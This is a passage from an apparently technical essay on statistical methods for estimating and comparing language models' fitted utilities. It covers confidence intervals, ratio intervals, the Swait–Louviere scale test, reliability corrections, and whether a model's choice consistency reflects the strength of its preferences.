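When data contain only a few contrary answers, some resamples will leave them all out. In the earlier example, a model reversed its choice once in 20 trials on a single pair, and that one answer kept every gap finite. A resample of the 20 answers omits it 36% of the time. The gaps in those replicates are infinite, and the software prints a number for them that depends on its settings. The researcher should count these replicates and report their share.

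A parametric bootstrap simulates new data from a fitted model instead of resampling the observed answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses one to test whether language models' choices are transitive enough for a random-utility model, drawing new win counts for every pair 1,000 times from the probabilities such a model implies and comparing the simulated violations with the observed ones. The same method can produce an interval for a utility gap. For 20 identical answers, adding half a count implies a probability of 97.6%, and simulating 20 answers at that probability gives datasets with up to about three contrary answers. The interval then has some width, but its upper end can't exceed 3.7 because no simulated dataset can be more one-sided than 20 out of 20.

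A Bayesian interval can extend further. It covers the middle 95% of the posterior, which combines the answers with a prior.

| Method for 20 identical answers | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| Resampling the answers | 3.7 to 3.7 |
| Parametric bootstrap | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Normal prior with standard deviation 3 | 2.0 to 8.1 |
| Normal prior with standard deviation 10 | 3.0 to 23.6 |
| One-sided bound | At least 1.8 |

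The prior largely sets the upper end, which almost triples when the prior widens.

Fitting software can usually compute standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood, without simulation. These standard errors rely on large-sample approximations, and Li and Xu doubt that the approximations hold for the small numbers of responses typical of preference surveys. They split the estimation error into a random part, a systematic bias and a remainder, and a curvature-based standard error measures only the random part.

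### Intervals for ratios

An exchange rate between goods with the same slope is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between the intercepts and a is the slope. Three standard methods give a confidence interval for this rate. All three should compute the interval for the logarithm of the rate, d/a, and exponentiate its ends. The interval for X per Y is then exactly the reciprocal of the interval for Y per X, and neither can include negative rates.

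The **delta method** approximates the ratio d/a with a straight line near the estimate. If the errors in d and a are independent, the squared relative error of the ratio is the sum of the squared relative errors of d and a. With d = 0.12 (standard error 0.04) and a = 0.5 (standard error 0.03), that sum is 0.111 + 0.004, so the relative error is 34%. The logarithm of the exchange rate is d/a = 0.24, with a standard error of 0.081, and the interval for the rate is 1.08 to 1.49.

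The **Krinsky–Robb simulation** draws thousands of values of d and a from normal distributions with the estimated means and standard errors, computes the rate for each draw, and uses percentiles of those rates as the confidence limits. It avoids the straight-line approximation but still assumes normal errors in d and a.

**Fieller's interval** includes every value r of the logarithm for which d − r·a is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

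(d − r·a)² ≤ 1.96² · (s_d² + r²·s_a²)

Here s_d and s_a are the standard errors of the intercept difference d and the slope a. If r is the true value, d − r·a should be zero apart from error, so the condition keeps the values of r that we can't reject given the data.

The methods agree when the slope is large relative to its standard error. In the table, the intercept difference stays at 0.12 (0.04) and the slope's standard error stays at 0.03.

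| Slope | Estimated rate | Delta method | Krinsky–Robb | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.08 to 1.49 | 1.09 to 1.50 | 1.09 to 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 9.5 | 1.5 to 26 | 1.5 to 27 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 0.44 to 278 | 0.00001 to over 100 million | Above 1.9, with no upper limit |

For a slope of 0.05, Fieller's condition holds for every large r, because the left side grows like 0.0025r² and the right side like 0.0035r². This happens whenever the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because the data are then consistent with a slope of zero, at which no quantity of X would make up for the difference. Fieller's condition also admits rates below about two in a million, which correspond to slightly negative slopes.

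In the last row, the delta method gives a finite range that is misleading at both ends. The upper end, 278, is not a real limit. The lower end, 0.44, suggests that the model might value X more than Y, although the intercept difference is three standard errors above zero. The data support the claim that the model prefers one Y to one X, but they barely constrain how many X would match one Y. A researcher should report the preference and the lower limit of 1.9 here, and leave out the figure of 11.

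The delta method does even worse when applied to the rate directly instead of to its logarithm. For the slope of 0.1, it gives an interval of −0.2 to 6.8, which includes negative numbers of lives, which are impossible.

A bootstrap of the whole procedure behaves much like the Krinsky–Robb simulation. Some replicates may have slopes at or below zero, and dropping them would hide the uncertainty that matters. With a slope of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.03, about 5% of replicates would have negative slopes. That is more than the 2.5% beyond each end of a 95% interval, so the percentiles fall among meaningless rates.

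The table assumes that the errors in d and a are independent. This is reasonable if both goods share one slope, the study uses the same quantities for both, and the errors in the utilities are independent and equally large. In that case, d is the difference between the two goods' average utilities. With a separate slope for each good, the errors in d and a are usually correlated. The intercept is the height of the curve at one unit, which is at the low end of the data, so an error that makes the curve too steep also makes the intercept too low.

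For the slope of 0.1, the delta interval changes from 1.2–9.5 to 1.6–7.0 if the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.9–12 if the correlation is −0.5. All three methods can include the correlation if the researcher estimates it. The bootstrap does so automatically, because d and a come from the same replicate, as long as every replicate repeats both the utility fit and the curve fit. Ordinary regression software, run once on the fitted utilities, treats them as independent measurements and ignores the errors they share.

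Willingness to pay is also a ratio, with the price weight in the denominator. Reusens and colleagues told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that a business traveller's company would pay for everything, and their formula valued access to the hotel's club at HK$92,562, in a study where no room cost more than HK$3,200. After they added three examples of expensive choices, the price weight became positive. So the HK$92,562 figure probably comes from a price weight close to zero, where Fieller's interval might well have no upper limit.

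### What published studies report

Several studies that fit utilities to language models' choices publish them without intervals, although papers on neighbouring questions often include them.

| Study | What it reports about uncertainty | What varies or is resampled |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Correlations between fits, single values for exchange rates | Wording, language, temperature, number of samples |
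| *How AI Systems Think About Education* | Single values for utilities | Nothing |
| *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* | Accuracy on unseen choices, intervals for a later experiment | Combinations of model, task and topic |
| Reusens and colleagues | Significance of each weight, box plots of willingness to pay | Paraphrases, option order, repeated runs |
| Marks and Vollberg | Intervals for fitted value functions | Simulated participants |
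| *Source Preference in the Wild* | Bootstrap of Bradley–Terry ratings | User requests |

The education study collected the most answers, 102,960 from ten queries for each of 10,296 pairs. It gives GPT-5.1's utilities to two decimal places, from −9.65, for a scenario that presents Western culture as superior, to +6.62, for one about accessibility. The scenarios ranked second to fifth lie between 5.07 and 5.17, and without confidence intervals a reader can't tell whether their order is more than chance.

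Resampling answers would understate the uncertainty in these utilities. All ten answers agreed on 74% of the pairs (7,606), so those pairs would be identical in every replicate. The extreme scenarios probably have the most such pairs. The study asked its questions in one wording, in German, so reanalyzing its data couldn't show how much the wording matters. The researcher reports that the fitted utilities correctly predict 92.79% of the comparisons, but these are the same comparisons used to fit them. That figure measures how well one ranking summarizes the answers, not the error in any single utility.

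*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested its fitted utilities on held-out choices, with accuracy from 88.9% to 100% across 28 combinations of model and topic. Its bootstrap intervals are for how often judges preferred work that a model had produced for an outcome it ranked highly, which was 51.2% of the time (interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The lack of intervals on the utilities matters little here, because the experiment compared outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of each ranking, and small errors rarely move an outcome from one to the other.

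Reusens and colleagues show why an interval from a single run can mislead. GPT-4o's willingness to pay for a harbour view was HK$116 with the rooms in one order and HK$365 with the rooms swapped. The weight on the view was not statistically significant in the first run but highly significant in the second. Their box plots, which combine three paraphrases with both orders, show this variation better than a narrow interval around either number would, but the researchers don't use them to calculate an interval for willingness to pay.

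The disputed exchange rates for human lives have no intervals either. Resampling the answers to the critic's reworded prompt would show whether GPT-4o's rate of 1.7 American lives per Japanese life differs from 1 by more than sampling error. To learn whether the rate is closer to 1.7 or to the published 10, a researcher would have to write many wordings of the prompt and resample the wordings.

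## Testing whether two models differ in preferences or only in consistency

If one model's utility gaps are twice as wide as another's, the two may have the same preferences but different amounts of choice noise, or they may weigh the outcomes differently. A confidence interval shows how precisely a study measured a model's utilities, but not which explanation is right. Economists who study consumer choice have a test for this, published by Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere in 1993, that checks whether multiplying one set of utilities by a single number gives the other.

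### Plotting one model against the other

Suppose three language models each answer three questions 100 times. Model A, from earlier sections, has equal utility gaps between its low, middle and high outcomes. Model D has the same preferences and half the noise. Model E has a wider upper gap.

| | Model A | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks middle over low | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Picks high over middle | 73 | 88 | 95 |
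| Picks high over low | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Utilities with noise fixed at 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 4 |

We can compare two models by plotting each outcome as a point, with its utility in one model on the horizontal axis and its utility in the other on the vertical axis. Any pure difference in scale produces a straight line. Plotting D against A gives the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4), which lie on a straight line with a slope of 2. Plotting E against A gives (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which do not lie on a straight line, so no single scale factor can turn A's utilities into E's.

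Health researchers use this plot for screening. *Discrete choice experiment to investigate preferences for psychological intervention in cardiac rehabilitation* fits a separate model to each group of respondents, then uses the plot to look for differences in scale and in preferences.

The plot needs no statistics, but reading a slope from it is risky. Sampling error in the horizontal values flattens a regression line, so if a fifth of their variation is error, the slope is a fifth too low. The positions of outcomes that always win or always lose also depend on the fitting software. Readers can't tell by eye whether a bend is larger than chance would produce.

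### The shared-utility test

The formal test compares two ways of fitting the same answers:

1. Fit each model separately with the noise fixed at 1, and add the two log-likelihoods.
2. Fit both models together with one set of utilities, multiplied by a free number s for the second model. This number is the relative scale.
3. Take twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the models really share their utilities, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard reference curve whose shape depends on how many parameters the second fit saved.
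4. If the statistic is small enough to be chance, fit the models together again with s fixed at 1, and compare that fit with the one from step 2.

With K outcomes and one noise level per model, each separate fit has K − 1 free utilities because the zero point is arbitrary, so two separate fits have 2K − 2 free parameters. The joint fit has K, counting K − 1 utilities and the relative scale. The difference gives K − 2 degrees of freedom for step 3. Step 4 has one. If a study describes options by k weighted features instead of separate outcomes, step 3 has k − 1 degrees of freedom.

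With two outcomes, the test has zero degrees of freedom, because rescaling can always match one model's utility gap to the other's if the gaps have the same sign. The smallest useful test has three outcomes and compares the ratio of the two utility gaps in one model with the same ratio in the other. Mazeika and colleagues' list of 500 outcomes would give 498 degrees of freedom.

For A and D, the joint fit does as well as the separate fits, so the statistic is 0. For A and E, the statistic is 6.5. If the two models shared utilities, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so we reject shared utilities. The joint fit for A and E makes the upper gap 2.1 times the lower one in both models, a compromise between their separate fits. It predicts that A picks the middle outcome over the low one 65% of the time, but the observed rate is 73%.

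Only the comparison of A and D goes on to step 4. The estimate of s is 2.0, and forcing s to 1 raises the statistic by 23.5, so their scales differ. The estimate for A and E is also 2.0, but it has no clear meaning. E's lower gap equals A's and its upper gap is three times as wide as A's, so the 2.0 is an average and would move towards 3 if the study asked more questions about the upper pair.

Ordinary software can run the joint fit. The researcher codes each comparison as +1 for one outcome and −1 for the other, multiplies the second model's rows by a trial value of s, and fits all the rows together. The researcher then repeats the fit with other values of s to find the one that maximizes the likelihood.

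Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, explain why the test works. Researchers can't estimate the noise scale of a single data set, but they can estimate the ratio between the scales of two data sets by using one as the reference. The paper concludes that researchers must rule out a difference in noise before treating a difference in fitted utilities as real.

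The choice of reference model is arbitrary, but it changes the published numbers. The same joint fit of A and D can be reported as utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with a relative scale of 2 for D, or as utilities of 0, 2 and 4 with a relative scale of 0.5 for A. In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt found that the reported weights from two choice experiments changed with the normalization, and they give examples of published papers that misread such weights. A study should therefore state which model's scale it fixed at 1.

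Buchanan and Foster's two Qwen 3 models are a real case close to A and D. They have nearly equal risk aversion, but their scales differ by a factor of two. Risk aversion there is a ratio of two fitted weights, and when a utility has only two weights, a shared-utility test compares that ratio.

### What the answers leave open

If the test doesn't reject shared utilities, noise alone can explain the difference between models A and D. But D could instead have the same noise as A and utility differences twice as large, and no test on choices can distinguish these two explanations.

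If the test rejects, the researcher may want to know how much of the difference is preference and how much is scale. This can't be determined from the answers either. If E has the same noise as A, it values the lower improvement as much as A does and the upper one three times as much. If E has a third of A's noise, it values the upper improvement as much as A does and the lower one a third as much. Both accounts fit the answers, and choosing between them requires assuming that the two models value some improvement equally.

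*Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, which compares Scottish and Swedish views on sharing health records, makes such an assumption openly. It lets the scale differ between the countries, which requires treating preferences for one feature as equal. It uses the purpose of the research as that feature because its weight had not differed significantly between the countries in an earlier fit. But that fit assumed equal scales, so if the scales differ, similar fitted weights imply different preferences. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence of equality. With language models, repeating the analysis with several reference gaps would show how much the conclusion depends on which one is used.

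The same problem arises in sociology. Paul Allison warned in 1999 that a logistic regression coefficient can differ between groups simply because unmeasured influences vary more in one of them. Carina Mood added in 2010 that unmeasured influences shrink these coefficients even when those influences are unrelated to the measured ones. In studies of language models that pool answers over several wordings, wording is one such unmeasured influence.

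In marketing, *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* warns that a large coefficient for a customer segment may reflect strong preference or just decisive answers. Its experiments used a single person who repeatedly picked the redder of two coloured boxes. The person favoured one side of the screen by about 60 to 40. Equal steps in redness were easier to see between redder colours, so the noise was not constant even in this simple task. The shared-utility test assumes one noise level per model, but a language model may likewise choose more consistently between sums of money than between nationalities.

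### Data that spoil the test

A model that never varies its answers will pass the test whenever it ranks the outcomes in the same order as the other model. Suppose model F picks the better outcome 100 times out of 100 in all three questions. Multiplying A's utilities by a large enough s makes the predicted probability of F's answers as close to 1 as we like, so the joint fit matches the separate fits and the statistic is 0. The test therefore checks only the order of F's utilities, and the result would be the same whether they were 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 9 and 10.

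A penalty or a prior doesn't help, because the test would then compare A with the penalty. The researcher needs better data about F, such as its next-token scores or its choices between lotteries.

When only some pairs are unanimous, the chi-squared curve becomes unreliable, and a simulation can replace it. The researcher treats the joint fit as the truth, simulates answers from both models, runs steps 1 to 3 on those answers, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The share of simulated statistics above the observed one estimates the probability of getting a value that large by chance.

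Repeated answers cause the opposite error, because the test treats each one as new evidence and its statistic grows in proportion to the number of answers. If the 100 answers per question in the example were 20 independent answers recorded five times each, the correct statistic for A and E would be 1.3 instead of 6.5, and we would not reject. At temperature zero, 100 repeats are close to a single answer. Answers to the same wording aren't independent evidence either, so a study with several wordings should resample whole wordings and use the same sample for both models.

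The test's result depends partly on how many answers are collected. With 100 independent answers per question, the test would detect the difference between A and E about 72% of the time. With 20, the number Mazeika and colleagues collected per pair, it would do so about 21% of the time, although E's upper gap is three times as wide as A's. With three outcomes, "no significant difference" from such a study is very weak evidence that the models have the same preferences. But real models' log-odds never add up exactly, and with enough answers any departure becomes significant. Reporting the largest difference in predicted probability between the joint and separate fits, such as the 65% against 73% above, shows readers whether a significant difference is also large.

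### The dispute over random scale

The Swait–Louviere test compares two labelled data sets. Economists also fit models to hundreds of people at once, with only a few answers from each, and they disagree about whether scale can be separated from preference at all in such data.

The usual model for choice data gives each person their own weights, drawn from a common distribution. Louviere and others argued that much of the variation between people is variation in noise, which raises or lowers all of a person's weights together. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig et al., 2010) presents a model with separate parameters for the two kinds of variation and compares it on ten data sets with models that allow only one kind.

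Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people differ in scale but argue that these models can't separate differences in scale from differences in weights. Choices determine only the product of a person's scale and weights. If the estimated weights on comfort and speed are 1 and 2 for half the people and 2 and 4 for the other half, the second half may choose more consistently, or they may care twice as much about both features. An ordinary random coefficients model with correlated weights already covers this case, because differences in scale make the weights correlate. If scale and weights are both lognormal, adding a separate scale term gives the same model, because their product is also lognormal.

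On this view, when the model with a separate scale fits better, it does so because multiplying two distributions gives a more flexible shape. The better fit is therefore not evidence that the scale parameter measures noise. The reverse mistake is also possible, because a model whose weights vary independently of each other rules out differences in scale and will exaggerate how much people differ in taste.

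Hess and Rose's argument seems right, but it doesn't undermine the shared-utility test. They say it has no bearing on work in which measured information, such as which group a person belongs to, determines the scale. A researcher who compares two language models knows which model gave each answer and can collect as many answers as needed from each. The objection does apply, however, to someone who pools answers over many wordings and estimates how the scale varies across them, because that variation could equally be variation in preference. Fitting each wording separately avoids assuming any distribution.

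### Comparisons that need no common unit

The unit-independent measures listed in the first section avoid the question of scale, but each has a limit that matters here.

- Predicted probabilities mix preference with consistency. A and D differ by 15 points on two questions and 10 on the third, although they may have the same utilities. The share of pairs on which both models favour the same outcome is less affected by noise, and for A and D it is 100%.
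- Rank correlation is 1 for A and E, whose utilities the test told apart.
- Pearson correlation responds to spacing, but it is still 0.96 for A and E, so a high correlation can go with a threefold difference in one gap.
- Cosine similarity can go badly wrong if the utilities aren't centred first. Suppose one model has utilities 0, 1, 2 and another has 2, 1, 0. Their preferences are opposite and their Pearson correlation is −1. Adding 10 to all the utilities changes nothing about either model's choices, but the cosine similarity becomes 0.99.

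Cosine similarity equals Pearson correlation when both sets of utilities have mean zero. Mazeika and colleagues describe their cosine similarities between models as correlations, which is accurate if they centred the utilities first, for example by standardizing them.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Noise makes two models' utilities look less alike than they are. If each fitted utility is a true value plus an error, and the errors in the two models are independent, then on average the errors add nothing to the covariance between the models but increase the variance of each model's utilities. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the errors shrink it toward zero.

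The reliability of a set of utilities is the correlation between two estimates from independent halves of the data. It equals the share of the variance in each estimate that is not error. Substituting it into the fraction gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2)

If the true correlation between two models' utilities is 0.9 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If both reliabilities are 0.98, it is 0.88. Two pairs of models with equally similar preferences can therefore have very different observed correlations.

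Noise in the fitted utilities lowers the correlation between two models. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities corrects for this. The reliabilities must be for fits to the same amount of data as the fits being compared, because a fit to the full data is more reliable than a fit to half of it. For example, a half-data reliability of 0.5 corresponds to 0.67 for the full data. It is simplest to correlate utilities fitted to half of one model's data with utilities fitted to half of the other's. When reliabilities are low, the correction magnifies every error and can even give a correlation above 1.

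Independent halves also have to differ in whatever the researcher counts as noise. If both halves use the same wording, comparing them shows how much the answers vary between samples, but not how much the utilities would change with another wording.

### GPT-5.4 and human choices

A comparison between a language model and people shows how much this correction can matter. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of fictional life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The stories varied in income, age at death, hardship at work and other features. They analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

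GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person did, but this might be only because its answers were less noisy. To check, the researchers asked some questions a second time, after four weeks for the people and in a new request for GPT-5.4, and correlated the two answers.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
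| Correlation with its own repeated choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Correlation with a person's choice, corrected for noise | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The last row applies the correction formula to the published figures. Before the correction, GPT-5.4's immediate answers correlate 50% more strongly with a person's choice than another person's answers do, and after it the advantage is about 15%. Abdel Haq and colleagues use a model that also allows for differences between people. It implies that about 20% of people truly prefer the less popular story in a typical pair, and that GPT-5.4 picks the majority's favourite in 86% of pairs when it answers immediately and 92% when it reasons first. These rates are rough, with standard errors of about 12 points.

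The researchers also allowed for scale when comparing preferences. If GPT-5.4 differed from people only in consistency, all of its weights would be the same multiple of the human weights. For immediate answers, the multiples were 1.27 for income, 1.84 for longevity and 0.87 for hardship at work. The researchers cancelled the scale by dividing each weight by the income weight, as in an estimate of willingness to pay. They note that if 20% of people answered at random, every weight would shrink by 20% and the ratios would stay the same.

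In these units, GPT-5.4 valued longevity about 45% more than people did and avoiding hardship about 30% less, but neither difference was significant. With reasoning, it valued longevity more than twice as much as people did, a significant difference. So the version with reasoning was better at predicting individual choices but worse at reproducing the trade-offs, which a test of raw choice agreement would not have shown.

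Their chart of the 28 basic stories is close to a Swait–Louviere plot. It plots GPT-5.4's value for each story against the human value, both in units of income. Because the unit is the same, identical preferences should give a line with a slope of 1, not just any straight line. The slope was 1.00 for immediate answers and 1.28 with reasoning, and neither differed significantly from 1. The comparison depends on the income weight, which divides every value, and on the assumption that income matters equally to GPT-5.4 and to people. That assumption is odd for a language model unless it is answering as a person would.

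### Do models' utilities converge?

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may explain why models' utilities converge as MMLU scores rise. The convergence appears in both their measures, the cosine similarity between models and the spread of utilities across models with similar scores. But consistency also rises with MMLU, so more capable models may have more reliable utilities, and it is unclear how much of the convergence this alone could produce.

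For standardized utilities, the squared spread across a group of models, averaged over outcomes, equals one minus the average correlation between the models. In the table, the true correlation stays at 0.9 and only the reliability changes. The table's last column will matter for lotteries.

| Reliability of every model | Observed correlation | Spread across models | Average error for a 50–50 lottery |
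|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

A rise in reliability from 0.5 to 0.98 would nearly double the correlation and halve the spread, even if the models' real agreement stayed the same. The published charts would look much the same whether agreement had risen or only reliability had.

Small models' reliability may be well above 0.5. If the roughly 720 answers per outcome in Mazeika and colleagues' design are independent, the standard error of a utility is about 0.075 in log-odds for a model that is close to indifferent. If a model's true utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5, it picks the better of two typical outcomes only about 64% of the time, but its reliability is still 0.98. Reliability would fall to 0.5 only if the model picked the better outcome about 52% of the time. A study that asks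 enough questions can measure an inconsistent model's utilities well, so sampling error alone probably explains the convergence only among models that answer almost at random.

Other kinds of noise could matter more. The researchers found that order effects are more common in smaller models. If a model has log-odds of 0.4 between two outcomes and adds 4 to the log-odds of whichever comes first, pooling ten answers from each order gives a signal about a quarter as large, relative to its sampling error, as it would be without the bonus. Small models may also be more sensitive to wording, and collecting more answers to the same wording doesn't average that out.

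High correlations are easier to interpret than low ones. With independent errors, an observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer in the roles of American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, so both sets must have reliabilities of at least 0.96. The utilities it gave as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Poor reliability is unlikely to be the reason, since the same model produced both sets. But a low correlation between two small models could reflect either different values or noisy ones.

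A reanalysis could decide the matter:

1. Split each model's answers into two halves, with equal numbers from each order of the options, and fit each half separately.
2. Correlate the two halves to get each model's reliability.
3. For each pair of models, correlate half of one model's data with half of the other's, and divide by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.
4. Check whether the corrected correlation still rises with MMLU.

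If the trend remains after the correction, more capable models really do have more similar preferences. If it disappears, the trend in the charts came from measurement. This test can use the existing answers. A stronger version would use different wordings for the two halves, but that needs new data because the researchers checked wording only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Models with reliabilities below about 0.3 are best left out, since the correction would magnify their errors too much.

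### Does expected-utility error fall with capability?

Models with higher MMLU scores tended to have smaller errors in their utilities for lotteries (a correlation of −87.4%). The correlation was −67.6% for lotteries whose probabilities the model has to work out itself, such as those that depend on an upcoming election.

Noise creates this kind of error even in a model that follows expected utility perfectly. The distance for a 50–50 lottery includes the sampling error in the lottery's utility and half the sampling error in each prize's utility. If all utilities have independent errors with the same variance and the researcher standardizes the utilities, the average distance depends only on the reliability. The last column of the table shows it falling from 0.69 at a reliability of 0.5 to 0.14 at 0.98, although the model handles risk equally well in both cases.

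The largest errors on Mazeika and colleagues' chart, about 1.0, are close to what random utilities would give (0.98 in the table). A weak model at that level may follow no rule for lotteries, or its answers may be too noisy to show one. Noise is a less likely explanation for the smallest errors, about 0.3. A model with a reliability of 0.98 should have an error of about 0.14 from noise alone, which would account for only about a fifth of the squared error at 0.3. The best models therefore seem to depart from expected utility, or from the fitted noise model, by more than chance would explain.

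Split halves can remove the noise here as well. With the noise fixed at 1 in both fits, the researcher computes each lottery's signed distance from its expected value in each half and multiplies the two distances. Independent errors cancel on average, so the mean of these products estimates the true squared distance. Dividing it by the covariance between the two halves' utilities, which estimates the true variance of the utilities, removes the unit. If this ratio still falls as MMLU scores rise, more capable models follow expected utility more closely. If it stays flat, the −87.4% mostly reflects their more consistent answers.

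## Deciding what a large utility gap means

We can't tell from a model's answers whether its utility gaps are wide because its choices have little noise or because its preferences are strong. Some psychologists and economists would say these hardly differ, because someone who tells two options apart more reliably perceives a larger difference between them. On that view, a consistent language model's wide gaps are real differences in preference. Critics reply that even a slight preference can lead to the same choice every time.

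### The case for treating consistency as strength

In 1860, the German physicist Gustav Fechner used the just-noticeable difference as a unit of sensation. An experimenter can't observe how heavy a weight feels, but can measure how much to add before a person notices the change. Fechner assumed that each just-noticeable difference feels equally large. Because people sometimes guess correctly, "noticing" needs a threshold. *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) gives the usual one, the smallest increase that a person detects at least 75% of the time.

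Thurstone extended the idea to things with no physical measure, such as the seriousness of crimes. His scale puts two crimes further apart the more reliably people judge which is worse. A Thurstonian fit with the noise fixed at 1 gives a scale of this kind. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the 75% threshold corresponds to a utility gap of ln 3, or about 1.10.

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit for comparing pleasure across people in 1881, writing that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz developed a version for group decisions in 1952. Each person sorts the options into levels they can tell apart, and a move of one level counts equally for everyone. Yew-Kwang Ng derived a similar rule in 1975 from the principle that society should prefer an option if at least half of its members prefer it and nobody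 prefers the alternative.

Argenziano and Gilboa describe a person by a utility function u and a threshold δ. The person prefers x to y only if

u(x) − u(y) > δ

and otherwise can't tell them apart. They take an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who pointed out that nobody can taste the difference between a coffee with no sugar and one with a single grain, or between one grain and two. Most people can still taste the difference between no sugar and a spoonful. Multiplying u and δ by the same number changes nothing about the person's choices, so we can set δ to 1 for everyone. If x is then two units better than y for one person, and y is one unit better than x for another, Argenziano and Gilboa hold that it makes sense to say the first person's preference is stronger.

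Under an axiom they call Consistency, society should prefer a change that affects only one person exactly when that person does, and should be indifferent if that person can't notice it. They also prove that society must then add up everyone's utilities after dividing each by that person's δ, at least for options that lie whole thresholds apart. This agrees with some common moral intuitions. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the parking space and the door, while another driver may not. A dollar makes a noticeable difference to a starving person but not to someone who spends $500 a day.

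Setting δ to 1 for everyone is the same as fixing the noise at 1, apart from a constant factor. In the first section, models A and B had the same utilities, but B had a quarter of A's noise. Their neighbouring outcomes are 0.9 just-noticeable differences apart for A and 3.6 for B. If we define noticing as 90% instead of 75%, the figures are 0.46 and 1.8, and B's gap is still four times as wide. Someone who accepts Edgeworth's proposal would therefore say that B cares four times as much as A.

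### Why fine discrimination may not be intensity

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that a person who discriminates finely between options does not necessarily feel more strongly about them. A person might always pick a blue pen over a black one but refuse to cross the room to get it, yet waver for weeks between two job offers. If we measure utility gaps by consistency, the gap between the pens is infinite and the gap between the jobs is close to zero. A defender could say the two jobs are about equally good, so a near-zero gap is correct, but this defense doesn't cover the pens, where a trivial preference produces the widest possible gap.

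The job offers may also be hard to compare, and Si notes that the loss from choosing the wrong one can then be much larger than a near-zero utility gap implies.

Argenziano and Gilboa consider a difficult case for their own approach, in which two people share two bottles of wine, one exquisite and one ordinary. One person is a connoisseur who perceives many differences between the wines, and the other perceives few. Maximizing the sum of just-noticeable differences gives the better bottle to the connoisseur, who may have acquired a refined taste by being rich enough to drink good wine. They respond by adding time to the model. Drinking good wine now teaches the other person to notice more later, so the total can be higher if that person gets some of it. This makes the distribution fairer, but it does not show that the connoisseur enjoys the good wine more than the other person does.

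Adding up just-noticeable differences also has formal problems. Ng's majority principle allows society to take one cent from a person who won't notice and give it to someone who will, which Argenziano and Gilboa regard as a kind of deception. Alexandrie (2023), in *Two impossibility results for social choice under individual indifference intransitivity*, proves that Consistency, which makes society indifferent to a change nobody notices, conflicts with a version of that principle. Consistency also conflicts with the requirement that if society is indifferent to each of two changes affecting different people, it should be indifferent to both together. For example, if two people each gain 0.6 of a just-noticeable difference, neither notices, so Consistency makes society indifferent to each gain. But a simple sum gives 1.2, which is above the threshold, so society prefers the two gains together.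 Any social rule based on this unit has to give up at least one of the three principles.

Alexandrie's results concern how to weigh people against each other. They undermine one reason for accepting that a more consistent chooser has stronger preferences, which is that this claim leads to a sensible way of adding up preferences. They don't rule out the claim itself.

### Whether a language model has just-noticeable differences

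Fechner's unit depends on a limit of perception. A person who can't tell 100 grams from 101 grams has no access to the difference. When a language model answers with a single letter, the sampling noise comes after the network has already computed a score for each letter. If the scores are 2.00 and 2.01, the difference is present in the network's output, and the model picks the lower-scoring letter about half the time only because the software samples at random. On Edgeworth's view, halving the temperature would double the strength of the preference behind a single prompt, and a temperature of zero would make it infinite.

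A defender could measure the scores directly and ignore the sampling. This removes the effect of temperature but also the unit, because without sampling no difference in scores is too small to settle the choice. The size of the scores also depends on training. Buchanan and Foster trained copies of a model towards the same risk aversion, and the largest scale among them was four times the smallest. It would be strange to say that the copy with the largest scale cares four times as much about investment returns as the one with the smallest.

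Option order offers another possible threshold. A model that always picks the first option when two options are close in value shows a clear preference only above a certain gap, like Luce's coffee drinker. If the first position adds a bonus b to the log-odds, the model favours whichever option comes first whenever the log-odds between the options are smaller than b. Temperature divides both numbers equally, so changing it doesn't move the threshold. We could then measure a utility gap in multiples of b, even for a model that never varies its answers. But b measures the model's bias towards the first position, so reducing that bias would make all of its preferences look stronger.

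Consistency may instead reflect competence rather than the strength of a model's preferences. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) describes earlier research on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a discount in exchange for a longer wait, in which smaller and older models had less consistent preferences. The simpler explanation is that larger models are better at comparing discounts with waiting times, not that they care more about them.

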